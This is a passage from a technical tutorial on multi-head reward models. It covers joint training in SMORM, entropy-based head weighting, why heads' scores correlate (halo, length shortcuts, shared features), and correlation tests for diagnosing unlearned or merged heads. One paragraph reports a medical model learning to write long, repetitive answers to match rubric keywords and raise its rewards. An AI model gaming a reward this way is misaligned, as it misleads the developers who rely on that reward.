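| Does not learn | Seems to learn | Too few or too noisy clarity labels, or a head that copies correctness |

If the head fails even when trained alone, the developer can train it on the correctness labels with the same settings. If it learns correctness, the optimiser probably works, and the problem is in the clarity labels or in a backbone that cannot represent clarity. If it can't learn correctness either, the developer can try to fit a few hundred responses exactly. If that fails with a trained backbone, the cause is usually a bad learning rate or a mistake in the code.

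The last row of the table needs careful reading because, with a label correlation of 0.8, a clarity head that only reproduced correctness would still correlate at 0.8 with the clarity labels. Testing whether s₁ − s₂ predicts y₁ − y₂, as in the rank sweep, can detect such a head.

### When joint training helps: SMORM

SMORM is the best-documented case of weak attribute heads improving when trained alongside a preference head. The gain varied with the backbone and the data. The accuracies below are from two preference tests and use the average of the attribute heads.

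| Backbone | Comparisons and ratings | RewardBench, alone → joint | RM-Bench, alone → joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 and UltraFeedback | 50.6 → 63.6 | 50.2 → 55.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 and HelpSteer2 | 55.8 → 65.4 | 51.8 → 54.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 400,000 and UltraFeedback | 76.3 → 80.7 | 57.2 → 62.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 40,000 and HelpSteer2 | 66.0 → 79.9 | 52.0 → 64.4 |

Chance is 50% on these tests, so the heads trained alone on Gemma with UltraFeedback had learned almost nothing about preference.

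In another experiment, with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, Zhang and colleagues made the comparisons from the ratings by adding up each response's scores. Accuracy on RewardBench still rose from 51.3% to 56.8% with HelpSteer2 and from 50.0% to 56.3% with UltraFeedback, so the gain did not come only from extra judgements. The model seems to have learned something from the comparison loss that it did not learn from squared error on the same labels.

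Zhang and colleagues also looked at single attributes on the RM-Bench pairs where the responses share a style but differ in key information. When trained alone on HelpSteer2, the correctness head scored the better response no higher on average than the worse one. After joint training, it scored the better response higher, with an average normalised difference of 0.43.

This might mean that the correctness head had learned correctness. But the average difference for helpfulness was also 0.43, and the preference head may instead have pulled both attributes towards overall preference. That would improve the RewardBench score, because RewardBench tests only which response people prefer. The correlation between each head and its own held-out ratings would settle the question, but Zhang and colleagues do not report it.

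They also prove that joint training lowers the error of both kinds of head. The proof assumes that the same backbone parameters are right for every head, so each extra label adds information about them. It therefore doesn't cover conflicting gradients or a lack of capacity.

### How the combined score can hide an unlearned head

Many systems combine the heads' scores into one reward, which can hide a head's failure. For example, if the reward is the average of the correctness and clarity scores, theclarity head could give every response the same score. With a perfect correctness head, the reward still correlates at 0.95 with the sum of the two labels.

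Learning the weights of the heads can make the failure even harder to see. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, studied this for a reward model with one head for each of ten safety rules, in work published the following year as *ENCORE* (2026). A language model rated the responses in about 70,000 pairs on every rule. For each rule, Li and colleagues computed the entropy of the ratings:

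H = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the share of responses with rating z. Entropy is zero if every rating is the same and highest if the ratings are spread evenly. Rules with higher entropy agreed less often with human preferences (correlation −0.93 across the ten rules). These figures describe the language model's ratings, not the trained heads' scores.

Li and colleagues also prove that some rules get almost no weight if Bradley–Terry training chooses the weights. The gradient for the weight of head k is the average of

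−(1 − σ(r(x⁺) − r(x⁻))) × (sₖ(x⁺) − sₖ(x⁻))

where r is the combined reward. If a head does not tend to score the preferred response higher, these terms roughly cancel, and a weight that starts at zero stays near it. The theorem calls such a rule "maximally entropic", but ratings can be spread evenly and still rank every response correctly. What the proof needs is an uninformative rule. An unlearned head can meet that condition, and if it gives every response the same score, its gradient is exactly zero.

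ENCORE sets the weights without training, in proportion to e^(−H/τ), where H is the entropy of a rule's ratings and τ is 2 by default. On the safety questions in RewardBench it scored 88.5%, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for a small network that learned the weights. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five groups of questions. The penalty for high entropy is mild. If ratings can take eleven values, the highest possible entropy is about 2.4, and a rule with that entropy still gets 30% of the weight of a rule with constant ratings.

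This method would not detect an unlearned head, because it computes entropy from the training labels. A head with decisive labels keeps a large weight even if its scores are constant. Constant scores add the same amount to every response's reward, so the other heads determine the ranking and the benchmark result may hardly change.

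## Why heads with different labels give correlated scores

A clarity head can learn a lot about clarity and still give scores that follow correctness too closely. Correct explanations may be clearer, or raters may let one overall impression affect both marks. A shortcut such as length may predict both labels. The pretrained backbone may also represent the two attributes with correlated features. Any of these can raise the cross-head correlation, but they need different remedies.

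### The covariance of two heads' scores

Let Σ_h be the covariance matrix of the hidden vectors over some set of responses. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, meaning each entry of h(x), and the other entries show how pairs of features vary together. The offsets have no effect on covariance, so for two linear heads

Cov(s₁, s₂) = w₁ᵀ Σ_h w₂

Dividing by the standard deviations of the two scores gives the cross-head correlation:

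Corr(s₁, s₂) = w₁ᵀ Σ_h w₂ / √(w₁ᵀ Σ_h w₁ · w₂ᵀ Σ_h w₂)

Suppose h(x) consists of two uncorrelated features. The first is general polish, with variance 9. The second has variance 1 and is high for accurate but muddled responses and low for clear but wrong ones. Then Σ_h = diag(9, 1). The correctness head adds the features, with w₁ = (1, 1), and the clarity head subtracts the second from the first, with w₂ = (1, −1). These weight vectors are orthogonal, since 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. But the scores have covariance 9 − 1 = 8, and each has variance 9 + 1 = 10, so their correlation is 8/10 = 0.8.

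Orthogonal weight vectors therefore guarantee uncorrelated scores only if all the features are uncorrelated and have the same variance. In this example, a second head with weights (1, −9) would give scores uncorrelated with the correctness head's, although the cosine between the weight vectors would be −0.62. But 90% of the variance in the second head's scores would come from the second feature, so they would hardly be clarity scores any more.

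The correlation also depends on which responses the developer uses to compute it. If a policy learned to write responses that varied less in polish, so that the variance of that feature fell from 9 to 1, the same two heads' scores would have a correlation of 0. The correlation between heads' scores is therefore only comparable to the correlation between their labels when both are computed on the same responses.

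### Attributes that go together

Labels in real datasets can correlate very strongly. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), at least three people rated each response on the five attributes used in HelpSteer. The table gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness in the two datasets.

| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
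| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

The high correlations between helpfulness and correctness are unsurprising, because a wrong answer is rarely helpful. At a correlation of 0.94, the difference between the two standardised labels accounts for only 3% of their combined variance. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on these labels with five linear heads on one shared representation. If the helpfulness and correctness heads in such a model correlated at 0.94, they would be reproducing the correlation in the labels.

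Wang and colleagues suggest that the correlation rose because nearly all HelpSteer2 responses were coherent, with an average coherence score of 3.6 out of 4, so their helpfulness depended more on factual accuracy. Less noisy ratings may also have contributed, since HelpSteer had only one annotator per response.

Coherence is the attribute closest to clarity. The paper doesn't report its correlation with correctness, but given how coherence and correctness each correlate with helpfulness, it must be between 0.18 and 0.76. The correlation of 0.8 between correctness and clarity is therefore slightly higher than these data allow for correctness and coherence, though clarity is a broader quality than coherence.

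### The halo effect

Raters can make attributes seem more closely related than they are. The halo effect is the influence of an overall impression on ratings of individual attributes, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to work by Thorndike in 1920. In a simple model, a rater's mark for attribute k is

yₖ = tₖ + g

where tₖ is the true quality and g is the rater's overall impression. Suppose the true qualities have variance 1 and correlate at 0.6, and g is independent of them and also has variance 1. The marks then correlate at (0.6 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.8. A developer who saw only the marks could not tell this case from one in which the true qualities correlate at 0.8.

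A rater's overall impression of a response can influence both labels, which is called a halo effect. If the impression comes from the rater's mood, the heads cannot predict it, and their scores may correlate less than the labels do. If it comes from something in the response, such as a confident tone, both heads will learn to reward that. Held-out labels from the same raters would contain the same halo effect, so comparing scores with those labels would not reveal it.

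In HelpSteer2, raters' errors do seem to extend across attributes. Two annotators agreed at about 0.79 on both helpfulness and correctness, on a statistic (quadratic weighted Cohen's κ) that behaves much like a correlation. If annotators' errors were independent, the average of three marks would have a reliability of

3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79) = 0.92

If the errors on helpfulness were also unrelated to those on correctness, the two averages could correlate at no more than 0.92, even if the two qualities were identical. The correlation in HelpSteer2 is 0.94. This suggests that annotators who overrated one attribute tended to overrate the other, though the excess is small and κ is only a rough measure of reliability. An annotator who misses a factual error will probably mark both attributes too high, so the pattern need not be a halo effect.

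Experiments can test for halo more directly. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* asks a language model to rate one attribute of an asset, then adds good or bad information about an unrelated attribute and checks whether the rating changes. In the metal spoon example, a developer could give raters two accounts that make the same claims, one clear and one muddled, and compare their marks for correctness. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) compared crowd workers who rated one criterion at a time with workers who rated several together. Rating several together reduced the variance of the marks, which the paper takes as a likely sign of halo.

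The effect matters for AI labels too, such as the GPT-4 ratings in UltraFeedback. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models mark 977 Portuguese essays on five competencies. He measured halo as the correlation left between a model's marks after a statistical model had accounted for essay quality, judge severity and competency difficulty. A first comparison, with trained human raters who had marked other essays on a different scale, suggested that the language models showed at least as much halo as people. A further check using the same scales found no credible excess over the human raters.

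Asking for each mark in a separate call halved the halo in Sunkavalli's exploratory test. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also judges one criterion at a time in its main runs, partly to avoid halo. The drawback is that the judge has to read the response again for every attribute. With human raters, a developer could have one person mark correctness and another mark clarity, but any impression that both people form from the response would still affect both marks.

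### A shortcut such as length

Response length can make two scores correlate even if the attributes they measure are unrelated. Suppose both scores include the term 0.3L, where L is standardised response length, and the rest of each score has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with length and with the rest of the other score. The scores then have a covariance of 0.09 and a correlation of 0.09/1.09, or about 0.08, which a developer would probably ignore.

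Suppose the policy starts to write some very long answers, so that the standard deviation of length is four times as large. The shared part then has variance 0.09 × 16 = 1.44, and the correlation rises to 1.44/2.44 = 0.59. The heads haven't changed, but a minor flaw now accounts for more than half the variance of each score.

Training on HelpSteer2 ratings should do little to make the heads rely on length, because the number of characters in a response correlates with helpfulness at only 0.08, compared with 0.20 in HelpSteer. Wang and colleagues argue that training a model to predict verbosity helps it separate verbosity from quality. A verbosity head might help in this way, but the other heads can still use length because each has its own weights.

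In *Quark Medical Alignment*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions, and two of their scoring rubrics gave credit for mentioning relevant facts. In early experiments, the model learned to write long, repetitive answers, which raised both rewards by matching more of the rubrics' keywords. The researchers then added a third rubric based on the number of distinct key facts per unit of length. Other remedies for long answers change how the heads are trained.

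### Pretrained features that vary together

Two heads can correlate too strongly even with perfect labels and no shortcut, if the backbone represents what the attributes share better than what separates them. Suppose a frozen backbone's features can predict 90% of the variance in the sum of the correctness and clarity labels but only 40% of the variance in their difference. The sum has variance 3.6 and the difference 0.4, so the predictable parts have variances of 3.24 and 0.16. If these parts are uncorrelated, the scores of the best linear heads correlate at

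(3.24 − 0.16) / (3.24 + 0.16) = 0.91

The two sets of labels correlate at only 0.8. Each head's scores correlate at 0.92 with its own labels and at 0.84 with the other head's labels. The developer would have to train the backbone or choose another one to recover more of the difference between the two sets of labels.

Some results from *reward-lens* suggest that hidden features vary together in this way. It used groups of RewardBench pairs to stand for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. For each group, it found the direction in the hidden space that separates better from worse responses, then compared these directions. The cosines between them ranged from 0.53 to 0.92 in the single-score Skywork model and from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM.

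In a separate test on the Skywork model, the directions for confidence and for hedging both pointed towards higher reward. Their cosines with the weight vector were 0.26 and 0.25. Confidence and hedging are nearly opposites, so both directions probably contain something else that the head rewards, such as more elaborate wording.

*reward-lens* compared components, as described earlier, by splitting each score into contributions from the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer. The final hidden vector is the sum of these parts' outputs, so the inner product of each output with the head's weight vector gives that part's contribution to the score. In the Skywork model, the last feed-forward layer was among the ten largest contributors for at least 198 of 200 pairs on each of helpfulness, safety and correctness. In ArmoRM, it was nearly as often among the top ten, but the next most common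 contributor was the feed-forward part of layer 30 for helpfulness and correctness, and that of layer 12 for safety.

ArmoRM has 19 heads, but by default the library analyzes the model along the average of their weight vectors. The results therefore show that ArmoRM uses different components for different kinds of question, but they don't show whether different heads use different components.

A component's contribution also did not indicate its causal importance. *reward-lens* replaced each component's output for a preferred response with its output for the rejected one. The rank correlation between a component's contribution and the effect of replacing it averaged −0.26 in the Skywork model and −0.03 in ArmoRM, but these averages come from only one pair of responses for each of three attributes.

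### Shared neurons can give opposite scores

Overlap inside a model does not necessarily make scores agree. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models based on GPT-2 and SmolLM2, two families of small language models, using comparisons about helpfulness, comparisons about harmlessness, or both. For each model, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on the kind of data it was trained on.

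The sets of neurons from the helpful and harmless models overlapped by about 50%, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. About two-thirds of the neurons in each set were therefore also in the other. Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30%. The overlap between the two models may come more from pretraining than from the two objectives, because both models started from the same pretrained backbone and its most active neurons may have stayed active.

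In the models trained on both kinds of comparison, setting the common neurons' activations to zero lowered accuracy by 10.0 percentage points on harmlessness tasks and by 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Doing the same to the neurons found in only one set lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The common set is about twice as large as either of the others, but this explains only part of the difference.

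Tanwar and Atanasova then copied the activations of the common neurons from a helpful model and, separately, from a harmless model into a mixed one. They assigned a score of 1 if both copies moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. The average score was −0.5 on harmlessness tasks, compared with 0.375 for random neurons, and close to zero on helpfulness tasks.

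Two models can use many of the same neurons and still prefer opposite responses. On RewardBench pairs about dangerous requests, the harmless models preferred the refusal 96% of the time and the helpful models only 0.2% of the time. All the models in this study had a single scalar head, including those trained on mixed data. The 50% figure therefore comes from comparing separately trained models and does not directly measure the correlation between two heads on one representation.

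### Double counting in a weighted sum

A developer who combines correlated heads into one reward has less control over it than the weights suggest. In the two-feature example, write g for polish and d for the second feature. The correctness score is g + d and the clarity score is g − d. If their weights in the reward are a₁ and a₂, then

a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ = (a₁ + a₂)g + (a₁ − a₂)d

Both heads add polish (g) to the reward, but the second feature (d) has opposite signs in the two heads, so its contributions offset each other. With equal weights, they cancel completely and the reward depends only on polish. Doubling the weight on correctness gives 3g + d, which still correlates at 0.99 with the equal-weight reward because polish has nine times the variance of d. If the developer removes the clarity head, d still provides only 10% of the reward's variance. For d to contribute as much variance as polish,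 clarity would need a negative weight half the size of the weight on correctness.

Correlation between scores matters more as the number of heads grows. Suppose half the variance of every score comes from one common feature and the other half is independent across heads. In an equally weighted sum of K heads, the common feature accounts for K/(K + 1) of the variance, or 83% with five heads. If three heads mainly measure polish and a fourth measures safety, equal weights give polish about three times the weight of safety.

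For a real example, Wang and colleagues combined the scores of their reward model as

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

They chose the weights that best separated preferred from rejected responses in RewardBench, then used the weighted sum to train other models. If the scores had the same standard deviations and correlations as the labels, removing helpfulness from the sum would give a reward that correlated at 0.98 or more with the original. The weight of 0.65 on helpfulness therefore shows very little about how much helpfulness itself affects the result.

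Double counting can be useful if two heads measure nearly the same quality with independent errors, because adding their scores reduces the noise, as in an ensemble. It is harmful if the heads share a feature the developer does not want, because the policy can then earn extra reward through every head at once.

### Redundancy weights in Quark Medical Alignment

Xu and colleagues reduce the weight of any reward that correlates with the others. They compute the correlation Cₖⱼ between every two rewards over the current training batch, and multiply the weight of reward k by

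Rₖ = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠k} |Cₖⱼ|)

If two rewards are identical and a third is unrelated to them, the factors are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so the two identical rewards together count as one. If every pair among K rewards has correlation ρ, their factors add up to K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ), which is also Afrin and Shihab's formula for the effective number of ensemble members.

The full weight is the product of a base weight, this factor and two others. One raises a reward's weight if the policy's average score is below a target, and the other raises it if average confidence in the responses is low. Before combining the rewards, Xu and colleagues put them on a common scale using means and standard deviations measured before reinforcement learning.

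With only two heads, the redundancy factor does not change the ranking of responses. Correctness and clarity would both have the factor 1/(1 + |C₁₂|), so their relative weights would stay the same and polish would still dominate. The factor can stop a group of similar heads from outweighing an unrelated head, but it cannot recover the differences within the group.

The formula also treats every correlation as redundancy. Two perfect heads whose labels correlate at 0.8 would each lose 44% of their weight compared with an unrelated head, even though the correlation is genuinely present in the labels. Because the formula uses absolute values, it equally penalizes two rewards that correlate at −0.8, even though they conflict rather than duplicate each other.

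Correlations across a batch are also hard to interpret because the batch contains responses to many prompts. If some questions are easy and others hard, all the rewards may rise and fall together across questions, even if they rank answers to the same question differently. Xu and colleagues trained the policy with GRPO, which compares answers to the same prompt, so correlations within each prompt would have been more relevant.

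The evidence for the redundancy factor is limited. Xu and colleagues removed it in one experiment and reported the results only as training curves. Without it, the honesty reward rose more slowly, another reward stayed lower and a practicality measure declined late in training. But removing the factor also increased the weights, so the change in scale may have caused some of these differences.

Physicians reviewed answers to 100 hard questions and found 9 severe errors from the model trained with all three factors and 21 from a model trained to keep the contributions of all rewards equal. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the redundancy factor. The rewards also came from separate models and rules, so neither experiment tested heads on one shared representation.

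## Diagnosing the failure from two kinds of correlation

A developer can distinguish most of these failures without looking inside the model. The test needs responses that were not in the reward model's training data, each rated for correctness and clarity. The developer computes the cross-head correlation between the scores s₁ and s₂, the label correlation between the ratings y₁ and y₂, and the correlation of each head's scores with each set of ratings. These last correlations form a table with a row for each head and a column for each attribute, and the diagonal holds the ground-truth correlations.

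### The decision table

The values below assume a label correlation of 0.8. The healthy heads predict 90% of the variance in both the sum and the difference of the labels. The correlated readouts from the earlier example predict 90% of the variance in the sum but only 40% in the difference.

| Condition | Cross-head correlation | Correctness head with correctness, clarity labels | Clarity head with correctness, clarity labels | s₁ − s₂ with y₁ − y₂ |
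|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy heads | 0.80 | 0.95, 0.76 | 0.76, 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Identical heads, both following the average | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.95 | undefined |
| Identical heads, both following correctness | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.76 | 0.95, 0.76 | undefined |
| Unlearned clarity head | 0.00 | 0.95, 0.76 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Correlated readouts | 0.91 | 0.92, 0.84 | 0.84, 0.92 | 0.63 |

Identical heads have the same row of correlations, which also shows what both heads measure. An unlearned head has a row near zero. If the readouts are correlated, the correlation between the heads' scores is higher than the correlation between the labels, and each head predicts the other attribute's labels better than a healthy head would. A cross-head correlation below the label correlation of 0.8 is not a failure in itself. If two heads each correlate at 0.95 with their own labels and make independent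 errors, their scores correlate at 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The last column is the difference test from the rank sweep, with both heads' scores standardised. It follows from the other numbers. Write S for the cross-head correlation, Y for the label correlation and Gₖⱼ for the correlation of head k with the labels for attribute j. Then

Corr(s₁ − s₂, y₁ − y₂) = (G₁₁ + G₂₂ − G₁₂ − G₂₁) / (2√((1 − S)(1 − Y)))

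For exactly identical heads this is 0/0. In practice two merged heads still differ by a little noise, and the result is close to zero.

The table shows which failure occurred but not what caused it. The next step in finding the cause is to train the unlearned head alone or, if heads have merged, to do a rank sweep or a run with less weight decay.

### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

This way of comparing correlations comes from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations into one matrix. They argued that a good measure should agree with other measures of the same trait (convergent validity) and differ from measures of other traits (discriminant validity).

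One of their examples is a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated each other on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and also took a word-association test for each trait. The peer ratings of different traits correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78, but the peer ratings and test scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. Most of the agreement among the peer ratings came from the method, though someone who saw only those ratings might have concluded that polite children are honest.

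In a reward model the attributes are the traits, and the heads and the human raters are two methods. Campbell and Fiske set four requirements, which translate as follows:

- Each ground-truth correlation should be well above zero.
- It should be higher than the other values in its row and column of the head-by-label table.
- It should be higher than the head's correlations with other heads.
- The attributes that go together in the labels should also go together in the scores.

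Identical heads that follow the average fail the second requirement, because each has a correlation of 0.95 with both attributes' labels. The third requirement is too strict for attributes that really are related. If two heads predicted only half the variance in both the sum and the difference of the labels, they would be weak but not merged. Their ground-truth correlations would be 0.71, and their cross-head correlation would still be 0.80, the same as that of the labels.

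Fixed thresholds have the same problem. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) gave language models two personality questionnaires and accepted a scale as distinct if its correlation with the matching scale exceeded its correlations with other scales by more than 0.40 on average. The healthy correctness head in the table would fail this criterion because its gap is 0.95 − 0.76 = 0.19.

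Campbell and Fiske also wanted the methods to be as different as possible. Held-out labels from the raters who labelled the training data are not different enough from the heads' scores, because the heads learned to imitate those raters. A third method would help, such as having experts check only the facts against a reference text. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) similarly used human ratings as its main standard because language models acting as judges might share biases with the models they rate.

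### Correlations as angles

The cross-head correlation and the ground-truth correlations limit each other. To see how far, we can treat each set of scores or labels as a vector with one entry per response and subtract the vector's mean from each entry. The correlation between two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so a correlation of 1 is an angle of 0° and a correlation of 0 is an angle of 90°.

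Angles obey a triangle inequality. Going from y₁ to s₁, then to s₂, then to y₂ cannot be shorter than going from y₁ to y₂ directly, so

angle(s₁, s₂) ≥ angle(y₁, y₂) − angle(s₁, y₁) − angle(s₂, y₂)

Suppose the labels for two attributes are uncorrelated and each head correlates at 0.95 with its own labels. If we treat correlation as the cosine of an angle, the two sets of labels are 90° apart and each head is 18.2° from its labels. The heads must be at least 90 − 36.4 = 53.6° apart, so their correlation cannot exceed cos 53.6° ≈ 0.59. High correlations with the ground truth therefore rule out identical heads when the attributes are uncorrelated.

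With a label correlation of 0.8, the labels are only 36.9° apart. The same calculation gives a minimum angle between the heads of about 0.5°, which hardly limits how similar they can be, and a maximum of 36.9 + 36.4 = 73.3°. Two heads that each correlate at 0.95 with their ground truth could therefore correlate with each other at anything from 0.29 to almost 1.

Identical heads do best if their common score lies halfway between the two sets of labels. Each then has a ground-truth correlation of

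√((1 + Y)/2)

This threshold is 0.71 for uncorrelated labels, 0.87 for Y = 0.5, 0.95 for Y = 0.8 and 0.98 for Y = 0.94, which is the correlation between helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2. If both heads' ground-truth correlations are above the threshold, the heads cannot be identical. But few reward models would reach a correlation of 0.98 with human ratings, so for HelpSteer2 the ground-truth correlations alone will almost never show whether the heads are identical.

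The cross-head correlation is not enough alone either. Two heads meant to score correctness and clarity might instead measure length and formality, and still correlate at 0.8, just as the labels do. A low correlation is just as ambiguous, because heads that output noise would also have one. *Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning* (2025) describes a reward model that scores each step of a software agent on five dimensions. The paper reports correlations below 0.47 between all of them as a sign of independence, but 0.47 is far from zero, and noise would give even lower values. The paper's ablations are better evidence that the dimensions are useful. On one benchmark, removing helpfulness lowered performance by 6.9% and removing coherence lowered it by 0.8%. These results still do not show that each score measures the quality it is named after.

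### Scores from different prompts

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so each head can have an arbitrary offset for each prompt. These offsets affect a correlation computed over responses to many prompts.

Suppose that within each prompt, two healthy heads have scores with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Each head also adds an offset to all its scores for a prompt, and these offsets have variance 3 across prompts. If both heads have the same offsets, their correlation over all responses is (0.8 + 3)/(1 + 3) = 0.95, and they look nearly identical. If the offsets are unrelated, the correlation is 0.8/4 = 0.2. In both cases, each head's correlation with the ground-truth labels falls. If the average label is the same for every prompt, a correlation of 0.95 with the labels within prompts becomes 0.48 overall.

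The remedy is to subtract each prompt's average from its scores and labels, or to correlate the differences between two responses to the same prompt. This is also worth doing for heads trained on ratings, because policy training often uses only differences within a prompt. For example, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, trained policies on two attributes with MODPO, in which the second attribute's reward model contributes only the difference between its scores for the preferred and rejected responses.

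The developer should choose the order of subtraction at random for each pair. If the developer always subtracts the rejected response's score from the preferred one's, most differences are positive for both heads. A correlation ignores the average difference, so it misses much of the heads' agreement.

Held-out comparisons need a further adjustment because they record only which response is better, not by how much. If quality differences are normally distributed and correlate at 0.8, their signs correlate at 0.59. Healthy heads would therefore appear too similar to each other when compared with the judge's choices, and even a perfect head's score differences would correlate at only 0.80 with those choices. Using the signs of the score differences as well makes the figures comparable.

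### Noisy labels

Rating errors lower the label correlation and the ground-truth correlations but don't change the cross-head correlation, because a head always gives the same response the same score. Healthy heads can therefore look like correlated readouts.

The reliability of a set of labels is the share of its variance that does not come from rating error. Suppose correctness and clarity truly correlate at 0.8 and both sets of labels have a reliability of 0.7. If the errors are independent, the labels correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Two perfect heads would still correlate at 0.8, and each would correlate with its ground-truth labels at √0.7 ≈ 0.84.

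The standard correction divides an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

r_corrected = r_observed / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

This gives 0.56/0.7 = 0.8 for the labels. For a ground-truth correlation, the head's reliability is 1, so the corrected value is 0.84/√0.7 ≈ 1. The cross-head correlation needs no correction because both heads have a reliability of 1.

To estimate reliability, the developer can split the raters into two groups and correlate the groups' average ratings. The developer then applies the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), because each group has only half the raters. A correlation of 0.54 gives a reliability of 0.70. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) used both steps in a study of attention heads, which are components inside a language model, not output layers.

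The correction is wrong if a rater's errors on different attributes are correlated, as they seem to be in HelpSteer2, where the corrected correlation between helpfulness and correctness is an impossible 1.02. Zhang and colleagues allow for this kind of error in the theory behind SMORM by assuming that noise in the preference labels is positively correlated with noise in the attribute labels. Having different people rate correctness and clarity reduces halo effects and also gives a better estimate of the label correlation.

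Noise affects the difference test most. With a reliability of 0.7, rating error accounts for 68% of the variance in y₁ − y₂, and even perfect heads would score only 0.56 on that test, so it is worth paying for several raters per response. Recording how sure raters are can also help. Wang and colleagues gave HelpSteer2 annotators a box to mark when they could not verify the key information in a response, and a developer with such marks could repeat the analysis without the uncertain ratings. Marsh et al. extend Campbell and Fiske's method to latent correlations, which estimate how the underlying qualities correlate once measurement error is removed.

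### Heads that hardly vary

Calculating a correlation involves dividing by the standard deviation of the scores. If a clarity head gives almost every response the same score, its correlations depend on rounding errors or a few odd responses, such as empty ones, so they can be high or low without meaning anything. In an extreme version of this problem, *reward-lens* reported an infinite effect size for repetition bias because its test had only one pair of responses and no variance. The paper marks this result as an artefact.

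The developer should therefore check the standard deviation of each head's scores before reading any correlation. If the labels are standardised and a head minimises squared error, its scores should have a standard deviation about equal to its ground-truth correlation. A head with a standard deviation of 0.02 can reduce the squared error by at most 4%, however well its scores correlate with the labels. For heads trained on comparisons, the developer should instead check the standard deviation of score differences within prompts.

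Rounding can erase small differences between a head's scores. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which values between 2 and 4 come in steps of about 0.016. If a head's scores average 3 and have a standard deviation of 0.01 before rounding, nearly all of them round to two or three values.

### Too few responses

With 100 responses, an observed correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.72 to 0.86, which is barely enough to distinguish healthy heads from correlated readouts at 0.91. With 25 data points, the number of language models in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument*, a correlation of 0.5 has an interval from 0.13 to 0.75. With two data points, a correlation is always 1 or −1 unless a variable is constant. One module of *reward-lens* correlates a reward model's behaviour across kinds of misalignment using one to three test pairs for each kind. It gave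 the Skywork model the maximum risk score of 1.00, but the paper warns that the underlying correlations are degenerate.

The label correlation and the cross-head correlation come from the same responses, so their sampling errors partly cancel in the gap between them. A bootstrap accounts for this. The developer draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the responses to each prompt together, and recomputes the gap each time. Tsoi and Dönmez used 10,000 such resamples for differences in average scores. A model with 19 heads has 171 pairs of heads, so a few gaps will look large by chance.

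### Attributes that move together in the test data

If the more correct response is nearly always the clearer one as well, a clarity head that copies correctness will pass almost any test. In HelpSteer, Tsoi and Dönmez found 21,184 pairs of responses that differed in both helpfulness and correctness, and the more helpful response was the less correct one in only 2.7% of them. A correctness head that reproduced the helpfulness ratings would be right on the other 97.3%, and a test set of 1,000 such pairs would contain only about 27 that could reveal the copying.

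The share is so low partly because Tsoi and Dönmez left out ties. Two responses with the same helpfulness rating and different correctness ratings would be informative, but they do not count because neither is preferred on helpfulness.

The wording of the rating scales also contributes to the correlation. The top correctness rating in HelpSteer2 requires a response to complete any task in the prompt and include all necessary detail, so a response that fails to do the task loses marks on both correctness and helpfulness by definition.

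Conflict pairs give a simple test for identical heads. If the accurate but muddled account of the metal spoon is paired with the clear but wrong one, the correctness head should prefer the first and the clarity head the second. When both heads rank the accounts the same way, exactly one head is right. Over a set of conflict pairs, the accuracies of two identical heads therefore add up to 100%, compared with 200% for two perfect heads. With normally distributed labels that correlate at 0.8, about 20% of random pairs are in conflict, so 1,000 random pairs would provide about 200 conflict pairs.

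### Pairs that differ in one attribute

A developer can also build pairs in which only one attribute changes. Replacing "feels colder" with "is colder" in an explanation of the metal spoon makes it wrong but leaves it equally clear. Shuffling the explanation's sentences makes it harder to follow without changing its claims.

The change in the other head's score is the important result. If an edit lowers correctness by 2 points and leaves clarity the same, the scores from healthy correctness and clarity heads change by −2 and 0, while the scores from identical heads that follow the average of the two attributes both change by −1. The identical correctness head still ranks the pair correctly, and the clarity head would also rank pairs correctly if they differed only in clarity. A test that measures only each head's accuracy on its own attribute would therefore pass both. For every kind of edit,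 the developer should record the average change in each head's score, divided by the standard deviation of that head's scores.

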